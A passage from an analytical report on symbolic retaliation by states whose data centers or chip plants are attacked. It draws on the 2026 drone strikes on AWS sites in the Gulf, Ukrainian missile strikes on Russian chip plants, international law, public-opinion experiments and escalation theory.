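# Symbolic retaliation by a state whose data centers or chip supply have been attacked

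## Strikes on data centers and chip plants, and what counts as a symbolic reply

A state retaliates symbolically when it answers an attack publicly to show that it has responded, without trying to do comparable damage. In 2026 such gestures became an option after a new kind of loss, as states at war began to hit data centers, which run cloud services and artificial intelligence, and to wreck plants that make microchips. A government that has lost such a site faces voters, officials and generals who want to see a response, and an attacker who can strike again. It can strike something abroad that the attacker can easily spare, such as an empty depot, publicly pledge to rebuild, expel diplomats, unveil a new AI model or chip, or respond with words alone. These limited replies differ in domestic appeal, which is how far they satisfy the public, elites and armed forces at home that the government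 has responded, and in escalation risk, which is the chance that they lead the attacker to strike again or to strike harder.

### The targets

A data center houses networked computer servers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Some serve banking apps and email, some train and run AI models, and some do both. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (October 2026) puts the historical average at about 100,000 square feet, and sites for frontier AI can be much larger. Most stand above ground and cannot be hidden or moved. An attacker can disable one without hitting the servers, because chillers, diesel generators and gas turbines sit in the open. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, quotes a Carnegie Endowment analyst as saying that losing some of the chillers can take a whole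 site offline. Owners planned for hackers and natural disasters but not for missiles, according to *Clouds of war* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

A chip supply chain runs from the firms that design processors, through the makers of specialized machines and materials, to the fabrication plants (fabs) that print circuits onto silicon wafers, and then to packaging and testing. Fabs are the hardest link to replace. They need cleanrooms with filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip, and their machines take far longer to obtain and tune than the building takes to reconstruct. The world relies heavily on plants in Taiwan for the most advanced AI chips. Losing chip supply also makes a destroyed data center harder to replace, because a country can put up a new building fairly quickly but cannot equip it if nobody will sell it processors. The Council on Foreign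 Relations gives the example of Yandex, often called Russia's Google, whose supercomputers run on American-designed Nvidia chips that Russia cannot easily buy again.

### The strikes of 2026

On 28 February 2026, US and Israeli forces attacked Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring states, some at US bases and others at airports, hotels, and oil and gas sites. Before sunrise on 1 March, Shahed attack drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. A drone strike nearby damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, leaves open whether that drone narrowly missed the data center or had another target. UNIDIR counts the episode as the first documented case of a military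 operation deliberately targeting commercial data centers.

AWS divides each region into "availability zones", physically separate data centers with their own power, cooling and networks, so that customers can keep operating if one fails. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the UAE. About 60 AWS services in the region failed or were disrupted, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and water from fire suppression systems added to the blast damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* lists businesses that reported problems, including the ride-hailing and delivery platform Careem, two payments firms and three of the largest banks in the UAE.

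Amazon at first said that falling "objects" had caused sparks and a fire, and did not attribute the damage to drones until about a day later, on the evening of 2 March (w.media, *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, 2026). It then warned that recovery would be prolonged (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). In September it gave up on recovering data held only in one of the UAE zones (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

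The Fars news agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in the enemy's military and intelligence work. Tom's Hardware reports the claim more strongly, writing that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) said it struck the site because AWS hosts US military workloads there. AWS would not comment. Just Security notes that it is unclear how striking a data center could reveal its role, and that the law requires an attacker to determine that role before attacking. The US military does use AWS, but it generally requires contractors to keep its data inside the United States, and no public evidence links these three sites to the fighting.

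*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defense think tank, suggests more plausible motives. Iran may have wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, hurt American technology shares, and make people feel the war when they suddenly could not pay for things. Since Iran almost certainly did not know whether any military work ran on the servers, RUSI reads the strikes mostly as a message to everyone who supports US military power.

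In April the IRGC also said it had destroyed an Amazon cloud center in Bahrain in retaliation for the "assassinations" of Iranians, according to Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). In July it announced another such strike, in response to US attacks on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* notes that AWS's public status page did not confirm the July claim. Iran presented both strikes as retaliation, so a government that responds to such a strike may be continuing an exchange that the other side traces to an earlier attack. That autumn, Russia struck Ukrainian data centers and Ukraine hit three of Yandex's in retaliation.

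Chip plants have also been attacked, though so far for the weapons parts they make. On 10 March Ukraine fired British Storm Shadow missiles at Kremniy El, a microelectronics plant in the Russian city of Bryansk, which Reuters (2026) describes as a producer of missile components. The Kyiv Independent reported that drones had already attacked the plant six times without doing critical damage. The missile did more damage because its 450-kilogram warhead pierces the structure before exploding inside, among the cleanroom equipment. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, judged that Russia would probably have to shut the plant down. On 22 June Ukrainian missiles hit a second plant, in Voronezh, which Ukraine's military says makes electronic components for Russian forces. The attack killed at least five people, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Strikes Electronics Plant in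 Voronezh, Killing At Least 5* (2026). These cases are good evidence of how an attack can disable a chip plant, but weaker evidence of how a government would respond to losing its AI hardware, since Russia was already fighting a full-scale war against the state that fired the missiles.

### Sabotage as a strategy

Before anyone had bombed a data center, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states threaten to do so. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, and the expectation of sabotage is meant to keep everyone from trying. The measures form a ladder that starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage such as degrading a training run or making chips fail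 more often, open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, and physical strikes on the same sites. At the top are attacks on many data centers at once and threats against assets unrelated to AI. They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, and they want every state to know the ladder in advance so that nobody misreads an act of sabotage and escalates. Hendrycks and Khoja later defended the scheme against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). One of those critics, Wildeford, argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAIM does not work like mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff on which it is modeled. For this report, the relevant difference is that nuclear deterrence relies on the fear of devastating retaliation, whereas under MAIM the sabotage comes first, and the standoff stays limited only if the state that has lost its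 project accepts the loss or responds mildly. The ladder sets out what the saboteur may do but not how the attacked state may respond, and a symbolic reply is one option for filling that gap.

### What makes a reply symbolic

The struck state is the state on whose territory the data center or chip plant stands, and the attacker is the state that carried out the first strike on the facility. Symbolic retaliation is a public reply by the struck state that is meant to show it has answered the attack, not to inflict comparable damage.

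Under that definition, the reply must be public, so secret sabotage does not count. A state that quietly corrupts the attacker's servers may have taken revenge, but nobody at home can see it. The act must also be a reply, which means the government has to tie it to the attack. Rebuilding counts as symbolic retaliation, in the form of announced rebuilding, when a president stands in front of the ruins and promises a bigger site, but not when a company simply orders new servers. Similarly, laboratories release AI models all the time, and a launch becomes a showcase release only when the government presents it as proof that the attack failed to stop the country's technical progress.

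The condition about damage separates symbolic retaliation from a reply in kind, which hits the same type of target and aims at comparable damage. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex were a reply in kind. A symbolic strike hits a low-value target, whose loss would do the original attacker little harm in lives, military strength or money. Many replies are neither. If the UAE had sent aircraft to destroy Iranian air bases, it would have hit a different type of target from the one it lost, and the damage would have been too great for the raid to count as symbolic.

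A symbolic reply relies on its message for its effect and does little damage. Sending a message is not enough to make a strike symbolic, because nearly every use of force sends a message to somebody. RUSI interprets Iran's drone attacks in the Gulf as mainly a message, but they were not symbolic in this sense because they also cut people off from their banks and left some customers' data unrecoverable.

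### What the law allows

Whether a reply is symbolic depends on its purpose and the damage it does. Its legality is a separate question, and hostile replies fall into four main classes under international law.

| Class | What the state does | Lawful in peacetime? | Example after a data center strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | Takes an unfriendly step that breaks no legal obligation | Yes | Expelling the attacker's diplomats |
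| Countermeasure | Withholds, without force, something it owes the attacker, to make it stop or make amends | Yes, if proportionate and temporary, and normally after a demand to stop | Suspending an aviation agreement |
| Self-defense | Uses force to halt or repel an armed attack | Yes, if necessary and proportionate | Destroying the drones' launch sites |
| Armed reprisal | Uses force to punish a past wrong | Generally no | Bombing a government building weeks after the attacks have ended |

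Most symbolic replies, such as rebuilding on a state's own land, publishing a model, condemning the attack or expelling diplomats, raise no legal difficulty. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the use of force, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense, which a state can invoke to stop an attack but not to punish one. A symbolic strike fits that exception badly because the government picks a target whose loss will hardly affect the attacker, so the strike does little to prevent further attacks. In 2003 the International Court of Justice rejected a US claim that its attacks on Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988 were self-defense, partly because it did not find them a necessary response to the incidents that had prompted them. Governments still describe such strikes as self-defense because they would otherwise have to admit to a reprisal.

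Just Security argues that Iran's bombardment started separate armed conflicts with the UAE and Bahrain, because one state had opened hostilities against another. From then on, the law of armed conflict governed how each side fought. It binds the aggressor and the victim equally, and it does not settle whether a state was entitled to use force in the first place. A state may attack only military objectives, which are things that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. The prevailing view is that commanders must presume a target is civilian if they are in doubt.

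The second half of that test is awkward for a government planning a symbolic strike. Bombing an empty civilian warehouse would do little harm, but it is off limits because it gains no military advantage. A lone radar or a half-used barracks is a legally safer choice. A reply in kind against the attacker's own data centers would face every problem that Iran's strikes did, including the difficulty of finding out what the servers are doing. Even if some of the servers do serve the enemy's forces, states disagree about the rest. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective, so they do not count damage to the civilian servers inside against the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that this damage does count and that the attacker must weigh it against the military gain.

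### When the site belongs to a foreign company

The AWS strikes had more than one victim. The buildings were in the UAE and Bahrain, but they belonged to an American company that Iranian media listed as a "legitimate target" along with Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Most of the people who could not reach their bank accounts lived in the Gulf. RUSI suggests that Iran may have wanted to hurt both the Gulf states, by damaging their reputation as a quiet place to invest, and the United States, through its stock market.

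The definition of the struck state relies on territory because it is the most workable way to decide who was attacked. Drones that cross a border and explode are a use of force against the country they land in, whoever owns the property they hit. Just Security's finding that Iran was in armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain does not depend on who owned the data centers. Ownership would be a poor guide because technology companies in the Gulf own some sites, rent others and run others with local partners, so the identity of the victim would depend on the terms of a lease.

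The location of an attack does not settle which state should respond. The United States was already bombing Iran when the drones hit, so no one could have identified another American raid as the reply to the loss of Amazon's servers. The US would also have needed a request from the UAE for any use of force on its behalf to count as collective self-defense. One obvious symbolic reply for the UAE was to promise that the data centers would be rebuilt, but Amazon would decide whether to install new servers, and it was telling customers to move their work out of the region. RUSI leaves open whether governments should require physical protection for foreign-owned sites on their soil, and what the companies would owe in return.

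UNIDIR warns that a country's armed forces may rely on cloud services hosted in neutral states, so a belligerent trying to cut off those services could spread the war to those states. Other sites are harder to class as purely private property. Tech Policy Press describes Stargate UAE, a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, as the product of a partnership between the US and the UAE, and Iran has threatened it by name. If drones hit that campus, the UAE would still be the struck state, but Washington could hardly treat the damage as only a private company's loss. Both governments might feel obliged to respond, and the attacker would have to judge whether to expect one reply or two.

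### When a symbolic reply kills

Suppose a state that has been attacked retaliates by firing at a radar post it believes is empty, and kills a repair crew. The reply is still symbolic, because the definition depends on what the government intended. But the original attacker cannot verify that intent, and it has good reason to doubt a government that calls the deaths a mistake.

The strikes of 2026 suggest how far an attack's results can differ from its aim. Ukraine hit the main production building at Kremniy El at least five times with one of its more precise weapons, but the regional governor reported six dead and 42 injured, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026). Casualties were likely because the factory was working, and striking an empty post at night would be much safer. In Bahrain, however, outside experts could not tell from the damage whether Iran had aimed at the data center at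 all. An attacker would have the same difficulty judging what a struck state had aimed at in reply.

A symbolic strike can also lead to deaths when no missile goes astray. In January 2020 Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Nobody died on the bases. Hours later Iranian air defense crews, on alert for a counterstrike, mistook a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran for a threat and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. The accident killed no American soldiers and so gave Washington no new reason to retaliate, which makes it a poor guide to what happens when a symbolic strike kills the other side's people.

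A reply is best classified by its intention, and its escalation risk is best judged by its likely effects. If the actual damage decided the category, luck could change it, and no government could know in advance which kind of reply it was choosing. The original attacker can look for evidence of intention, such as a prior warning, a strike at an hour when the site is normally empty, a small warhead, or a single shot where the struck state could have fired fifty. The law of armed conflict similarly weighs the civilian harm that a commander should have expected, not simply the harm that followed. A struck state that killed the repair crew could cite both the evidence and this legal standard in its defense, but the attacker's government would still have to explain the deaths to its own public.

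## What the public at home wants after such a strike

A reply will probably satisfy people at home only if they can see it, connect it to the attack, know which state it is aimed at, and think it harms that state. The evidence comes mostly from survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly assigned groups slightly different versions of an invented crisis and ask what the government should do. Because the groups are random, a difference between their answers most likely comes from the detail that was changed.

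Such experiments are better at showing what moves opinion than at predicting how strong it will be when people are frightened and politicians are arguing on television. Many of the respondents were Americans, and none of the experiments described here involved a data center or a chip plant. Polls from countries that have lost such sites would measure reactions to real attacks. In Russia and Ukraine, though, the answers would reflect years of war as well as the latest strikes, and people in Russia or the Gulf monarchies may not want to tell a pollster that their government's reply was weak.

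### How an attack hardens opinion

States that use force to coerce assume that people who suffer harm, or expect to, become less willing to resist. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, tested whether an attack can have the opposite effect. In February 2016 they recruited 1,761 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. All five groups read about a tense dispute over whether US forces may operate in the East China Sea, and one group read nothing more. Another read that China had deliberately shot down an American military plane, killing the pilot. Two groups read that a Chinese plane had made dangerous passes at an American one. In one version the planes narrowly missed each other, and in the other they collided and the American pilot died. The last group read that a pilot had died when his plane crashed in a storm.

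| Share of respondents willing to | No incident | Plane shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Use force to assert US claims | 40% | 64% |
| Accept at least a low risk of war | 42% | 58% |
| Accept some economic cost | 57% | 66% |
| Accept some military deaths | 27% | 38% |

The attack raised support for force from a minority to a clear majority of respondents. Its effects were six to ten times as large as the effect of telling respondents that US forces in the area were stronger than China's rather than weaker. But the share who would accept any risk of war, however high, rose only from 3% to 6%.

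Dafoe and colleagues attribute the change to reputation and honor. People may think that a country which gives way after an attack invites more of them, or they may simply find giving way shameful. The other versions of the story helped to rule out two rival explanations. Only luck separated the collision from the near miss, so both revealed nearly the same things about China, yet the collision raised support for force from 46% to 58%. That makes it less likely that opinion changed because the attack taught people something new about the enemy, for instance that it was more aggressive than they had thought. The collision also raised tolerance for economic costs, but its effects on tolerance for deaths and for the risk of war were too small to distinguish from chance. The death in the storm did not harden opinion on any of the four measures, which is evidence against the explanation that any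 loss makes people want to carry on so that it will not have been in vain.

People may react very differently to a data center fire started by a drone than to one started by a faulty cooling unit, even if both take down the same apps. Amazon's first account of the damage in the UAE mentioned only "objects" that caused sparks, which sounded more like an accident than an attack.

A pilot died in both versions that hardened opinion. Dafoe and colleagues conclude from their review of past crises that deaths provoke people more than anything else about an incident, and that a few can be enough. They recall that the French general Foch, asked in 1910 for the smallest British force that would be of practical help, requested a single soldier and promised to make sure the man died. Data centers employ few people for their size, so a strike at night may kill nobody.

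### Destroyed machines and dead people

Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, compared how deaths and financial losses affect that support. Their experiment had 1,848 participants in the United States, Britain and Israel. All except a control group watched a realistic television news report of a terrorist attack on the railways. In some versions, a train derailed, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In others, the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Each outcome followed a cyberattack in one version and a conventional attack in another. All participants then rated their support for missile strikes and cyber strikes against the perpetrator on a scale from 1 to 6.

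A deadly cyberattack produced as much support for retaliation as a deadly conventional attack. A cyber theft that killed no one produced less, by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. This difference came mainly from the British and Israeli respondents, and the American sample showed none. The gap is modest, and it may be smaller still if a drone burns down a data center without killing anyone, because that is a physical attack and the cyber theft was not.

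Surprisingly, the control group, which had seen no report, wanted as much retaliation as the people who had watched the one about the derailment. A follow-up with 737 respondents found that the control group had been imagining an attack with many casualties. If people assume the worst when they lack details, a government that wants to keep its options open should quickly announce that nobody died, provided that is true.

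Even if an attack kills nobody, very expensive damage may lead the public to demand retaliation. Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave asked Americans how the country should retaliate for various cyberattacks. According to the summary in The World's *Ladder Theory Part II* (2022), respondents chose harsher retaliation as the harm grew, and the harshest when many people died, but they treated billions of dollars in damage like several deaths. A large AI campus costs billions of dollars, so destroying one could provoke as strong a demand for retaliation as killing a few people would, at least once the public learns the cost, which a government can publicize or play down.

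*Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023), by contrast, found high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the damage. The study also varied the means of attack, how certain the government was about who did it, and when it found out. This result would fit with the others if damage affects how harsh a reply people want more than whether they want one. Leal and Musgrave's respondents chose between milder and harsher responses, and Shandler and colleagues' final scale covered only strikes, leaving out sanctions and diplomacy. If this reading is right, people whose country has lost machines but no lives will insist on a response but accept a mild one, so a symbolic reply suits them well. This is still a conjecture, and an experiment that asked people both whether to retaliate and how harshly for the same destroyed building could easily overturn it. The next section covers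 wargames about downed drones, which test the contrast between machines and crews more directly.

Many people may have disliked the data center before it was attacked. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,320 adult citizens, found that 61% of Americans opposed the construction of a data center near their home in the summer of 2026, up 12 points from four months earlier. A president who publicly mourns the building could therefore misjudge the mood. But people who object to the noise and the electricity bill may still be furious when a foreign state destroys it, because the reasoning about honor depends on who did the damage and hardly at all on whether people liked what they lost.

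### How people feel a strike they never saw

On Friday 9 October 2026, Yandex announced that drones had hit two of its data centers, in the town of Sasovo and the Kaluga region. By Sunday a third, near Vladimir, was also offline. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that millions of Russians use the company's services every day, and that many could not open certain websites and apps that weekend. Yandex runs a search engine, maps and a taxi service, so when its services fail, people hundreds of kilometers from the strikes may be unable to find an address or order a ride home. The March strikes in the UAE had affected bank customers and ride-hailing users in the same way.

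Few other targets affect so many people without injuring them. A destroyed radar station may matter more to the country's defense, but most citizens would learn of it only from the news. An outage can also make people angry, and anger seems to drive their support for retaliation. Shandler and colleagues found that all four railway reports, including those about stolen card money, left viewers angrier than the control group, and that anger accounted for much of the added support for strikes. Anxiety and a sense of threat did not play the same role. A shopper whose payment fails may at first be angry with the bank or the app. That anger turns toward the attacker only when somebody explains why the payment failed, so the government's first statement can affect how much retaliation people demand.

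People may also mind what happens to their data more than what happens to the building. In *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism*, an experiment in the same three countries, respondents were more likely to call an attack terrorism if it released sensitive data than if it caused an explosion. This result applies only loosely to a bombed data center, because a bomb usually destroys data or makes it unreachable rather than exposing it. Still, the effects of lost data last, unlike those of an ordinary outage. Users of a taxi app have little to remind them of the strike once engineers have moved the app to other servers, but a firm that has permanently lost its records will remember the strike for years.

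### What a reply has to do

The experiments support some of the four features better than others, since researchers have mostly asked people about force and seldom about gestures.

The best evidence is on how attribution affects support for retaliation. In a study described by Georgia Tech, Shandler and two colleagues gave 2,025 people pairs of scenarios about a cyberattack on the United States. In one, for example, the intelligence services might be 70% certain that China was responsible, and in the other 40% certain that it was the United Kingdom. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell. Hedgecock and Sukin likewise found that an attack's covertness (how surely and how soon the government could attribute it) mattered more to respondents than the damage or the weapon. Missiles and drones are usually easier to trace than malware. The covert sabotage in the MAIM proposal would be much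 harder to retaliate against publicly, because a government whose chips keep failing may be unable to name an attacker.

Even a government that knows who attacked it may prefer not to say so. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, distinguish uncertainty about the attacker from deniability, where the attacker has planned the act so that it can disown it. Iran denied any part in the 2019 attacks on Saudi oil facilities despite video evidence. They also cite research on cyberattacks in the Gulf, which found that governments chose calming, face-saving responses even when they were confident about who had attacked them. Naming the attacker makes a government's reply more satisfying to the public, but it also leads the public to expect one.

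A reply that is obvious to everyone at home may also look more aggressive to the attacker than the damage would justify. Another study that Sukin and Hedgecock cite found that an action's visibility influences how intense it seems to political elites in the United States, Singapore and India. An openly announced cyberattack might ease the problem, because the attacker's engineers would know how little it had done. Shandler has argued that most people cannot easily judge how serious a cyber operation is, so a leader can use one to satisfy the demand for retaliation while staying below the level of conventional force.

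The evidence that people must connect the reply to the attack is indirect. Dafoe and colleagues' respondents reacted to a death caused by China but not to one caused by the weather, so they presumably wanted an answer to a particular act. A step the government would have taken anyway, such as a long-planned round of sanctions, doesn't answer that act unless officials present it as a response. Journalists may then point out that it was planned before the attack.

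Whether a reply must hurt the attacker is the hardest of the four to settle. Dafoe and colleagues asked respondents to weigh six considerations. Avoiding a conflict that could kill people came first and punishing China came last, yet reading about the attack or the collision made people care much more about punishment. The harm need not be physical, though. Public apologies eased several of the crises they reviewed, including those over NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of an American and a Chinese plane near Hainan in 2001. The offender loses some pride by apologizing, and the injured side can save face.

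Chinese respondents also supported nonmilitary measures more widely than force in the country's maritime disputes. The Diplomat's *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (2014) reports a survey in which more than 80% backed stronger international publicity for China's position, and solid majorities backed economic sanctions and diplomatic steps such as canceling official visits. Only 41% accepted sending troops as an option in a crisis over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan controls and calls the Senkakus. The respondents were not reacting to a fresh attack, which would probably have made them more willing to support force.

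### Between fighting and backing down

Dafoe and colleagues expect leaders to lose support at home if they back down after a provocation, but a war can also reduce their support. If many people dislike both options, the government can offer them a symbolic reply instead.

How leaders justify restraint also matters. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, described a conflict between China and Japan to Chinese respondents in 2015 and measured how far they approved of a leader who made concessions. They then tested five ways of presenting the retreat. Approval rose above the baseline when the leader:

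- promised economic sanctions in place of force
- appealed to China's identity as a peaceful nation
- cited the cost of conflict to the country's development
- accepted mediation by the United Nations

It fell below the baseline when the leader backed down under American military threats, and fell most among nationalists and hawks.

Of the approaches that worked, the promise of sanctions comes closest to symbolic retaliation, because it gives people an action in place of the one they might have demanded. Two of the others offer only reasons for restraint. The approach that failed also holds a lesson for a struck state. If the attacker publicly threatens to strike again after any reply, a mild response that would otherwise have looked prudent begins to look like obedience. An attacker that wants a quiet end to the exchange would do better to make such threats in private, or not at all. However,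 the experiment concerned a dispute in which nobody had just bombed China, and an appeal to peaceful identity may sound weak right after an attack.

The public may become more open to restraint over time. Yue (2021), in *Harnessing the Masses*, surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese citizens in two rounds during the trade war with the United States, in August 2018 and January 2019. Protecting China's reputation for resolve raised respondents' approval of standing firm, and economic losses lowered it. In the first round, the losses had at most a fifth as much effect as reputation. By the second, after tariffs had risen, they had about half as much, and among people with a friendlier view of the United States the two effects were about equal. The public in a state that has been attacked might likewise demand a show of resolve most strongly in the first days and give more weight to losses later. However,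 tariffs do not kill people, and a second strike that did would probably renew the demand.

A well-received symbolic reply may not make a government more popular. Yue compared surveys from before and after two confrontations, the trade war and the 2012 dispute over the Diaoyu Islands. Hostility toward foreigners rose moderately, but general support for the Chinese government did not change. Leaders who reply symbolically may therefore avoid blame for weakness but gain little else.

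### Nationalists, officers and the company

A government has to satisfy more than the average survey respondent. Nationalist politicians and commentators want a stronger response, and they can make a mild reply look cowardly to everyone else. Researchers seldom survey such elites, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary people with strong views. In Shandler and colleagues' experiment, each step to the right on a seven-point political scale added 0.2 to 0.3 points of support for retaliation. Two steps therefore changed support at least as much as whether the attack was cyber theft or a deadly conventional strike. Among Quek and Johnston's respondents, hawks were also the most offended by a retreat under American pressure, so a government that depends on nationalists has less room for a symbolic reply than average public opinion implies.

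Sukin and Hedgecock ran experiments on cadets at the US Military Academy, who are training to be army officers. They compared a state's open attacks with deniable ones, carried out by cyber means or through proxies such as militias. The cadets were more likely to escalate after a deniable attack, meaning to choose a reply more severe than the attack itself, but their replies were less intense than after an open one. To explain this, Sukin and Hedgecock compare escalation to climbing a ladder. People readily climb a rung near the bottom because it takes little effort, but they still end up well below someone who started near the top. By that reasoning, officers would press for a response to cyber sabotage of a data center but would settle for less force than after a missile strike.

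Senior officers may push harder for retaliation than cadets, who have not commanded anything yet. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, Soviet forces shot down an American plane and killed its pilot. President Kennedy resisted pressure from his commanders to strike back and instead offered a deal that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted. A symbolic strike could also frustrate such commanders, because it uses weapons and risks crews to hit a target chosen for its lack of military value.

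The public will probably demand a response even if the target is privately owned. Leal and Musgrave found that Americans cared less about whether a cyberattack hit a business, a hospital or the military than about the attack itself. It is less clear whether Americans would demand retaliation for an attack on an American company's building abroad. *Rallying for Retaliation*, a study of US opinion, examines a related question by comparing attacks on an American base with attacks on an ally's.

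The attacked company has different priorities. After the first two strikes, Yandex told its users that its teams were working around the clock to keep services running and help those affected, and admitted that this was "not easy". After its own losses, Amazon told customers to move their work elsewhere. A firm with other data centers in the same country has more to lose from the attacker's next strike than to gain from symbolic retaliation, and it could reasonably ask the government to spend the money on air defense instead.

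## What makes the attacker strike again

After seeing the retaliation, the attacker has to decide whether to strike again. The retaliating state can influence that decision through how many people it kills, how much it destroys and where, whether it gives a warning first, whether it admits responsibility, and whether its response looks like the end of the matter. It cannot control what the attacker originally wanted, which affects how much these choices matter.

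### What the attacker was trying to achieve

Suppose a state burns down its neighbor's data center to punish the neighbor for sheltering hackers. The punishment is complete once the building is destroyed. If the neighbor then fires a missile into an empty field, the attacker has lost nothing and can let the matter rest. But if the attacker burned the building because it feared the AI model being trained there, it would care little about the missile and would watch for construction crews and chip orders. A promise to rebuild would worry it more than the missile, even though the promise kills nobody and breaks no law.

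The same reply can therefore carry very different escalation risks. Announcing plans to rebuild is about the safest reply if the attacker wanted to punish the state, but one of the riskiest if it wanted to stop a capability. In MAIM, the sabotage scheme that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed, attacks are meant only to stop capabilities. A rival that had wrecked a training run to prevent another state's dominance would have the same reason to wreck it again when the run restarted, however restrained the victim's reply had been.

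Iran's experience shows that a symbolic reply can end a round of fighting without settling the dispute behind it. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran gave warning and then fired missiles at a US air base in Qatar, killing no one, and a ceasefire followed within about a day. But the dispute over what Iran might still build continued, and in February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again. The 2026 war had other causes too, so it doesn't prove that Iran's capability alone led to the second attack.

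An attacker may also want to change somebody's behavior, as RUSI suspects Iran did when it hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf. It then has a reason to continue while the pressure seems to work, and it will probably watch investors more closely than the struck state's reply. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the Stargate UAE campus is reportedly under review. In October 2026 Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed. If the threats themselves are driving projects away, a well-judged symbolic reply from Abu Dhabi would do little to discourage more threats.

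Governments seldom know which of these aims an attacker has, and it can have several at once. Its actions are better evidence than its statements. If it attacks a site again once the site is back in operation, it probably cares about what the site does. If it strikes once and then publicizes the damage, it more likely wanted to punish or frighten. Such evidence takes weeks to accumulate, but the public wants a reply within days.

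### Answering in the same currency

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining between enemies, explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) why states so often make a reprisal match the offense in kind and scale. In one of his examples, from August 1964, the United States reported that North Vietnamese torpedo boats had attacked its destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, and President Johnson sent naval aircraft to bomb the boats' bases and an oil depot that supplied them. Schelling compared the raid to repartee and thought the choice of targets was a more precise message than Johnson's speech.

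He observed that states tend to keep such exchanges "in the same currency". When a reply matches the offense, the opponent can easily understand why it was hit and estimate how the other side would respond to another offense. It can also see that the other side accepts some limit. A reply with no obvious connection to the offense might look like the start of a wider campaign.

Schelling also thought that limits hold best when everyone can see them. Two armies can tacitly agree to use no poison gas more easily than they can agree on how much to use, where and against whom. "No strikes on data centers" is a similarly clear limit. Once both sides have broken it, no particular number of destroyed buildings is an obvious place to stop, which counts against replying in kind even when the reply is proportionate.

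A well-matched reply may keep one incident from growing, but it gives little protection when the incident is part of a larger contest. The torpedo boats had attacked on 2 August, but the second reported attack, which prompted the Tonkin raid, almost certainly never happened. Seven months after the raid, the United States began bombing North Vietnam continuously. Both governments were fighting over the future of South Vietnam, and no choice of targets could have settled that.

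A symbolic reply deliberately falls short of Schelling's standard of scale. It gives the attacker no new loss to avenge, but the attacker may conclude that its next attack will draw an equally mild response. This matters little if the attacker only wanted to punish, since it has no next attack in mind. But an attacker that wants to stop a capability now knows what retaliation to expect if it strikes again.

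### The data center strikes of autumn 2026

The exchange between Russia and Ukraine shows what can happen when the reply hits the same type of target and does heavy damage. Russia struck first. On 11 September, the Russian Defense Ministry announced strikes on data centers in the city of Kyiv and in the Kyiv, Khmelnytskyi and Dnipropetrovsk regions, including the Bi-Mobile data center in the capital (CNews, *Российские войска поразили пункты управления и дата-центры Украины*, 2026). On 20 September, the ministry reported hitting Bi-Mobile again and said the site handled intelligence for Ukraine's forces (Кашеварова, *ВС РФ поразили в Киеве дата-центр, который работал с разведданными ВСУ*, 2026).

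In the last week of September, the strikes began to disrupt civilian life more visibly. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes an attack on 25 September that damaged a data center in a Kyiv office building. Its owner, the telecom company Datagroup, kept its services running from backup sites. The next day a strike shut down a Cosmonova data center, and several television channels went off the air. Russia's Defense Ministry justified the campaign on military grounds, then posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox" with the comment "Mandatory!" By 8 October Russian forces had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026).

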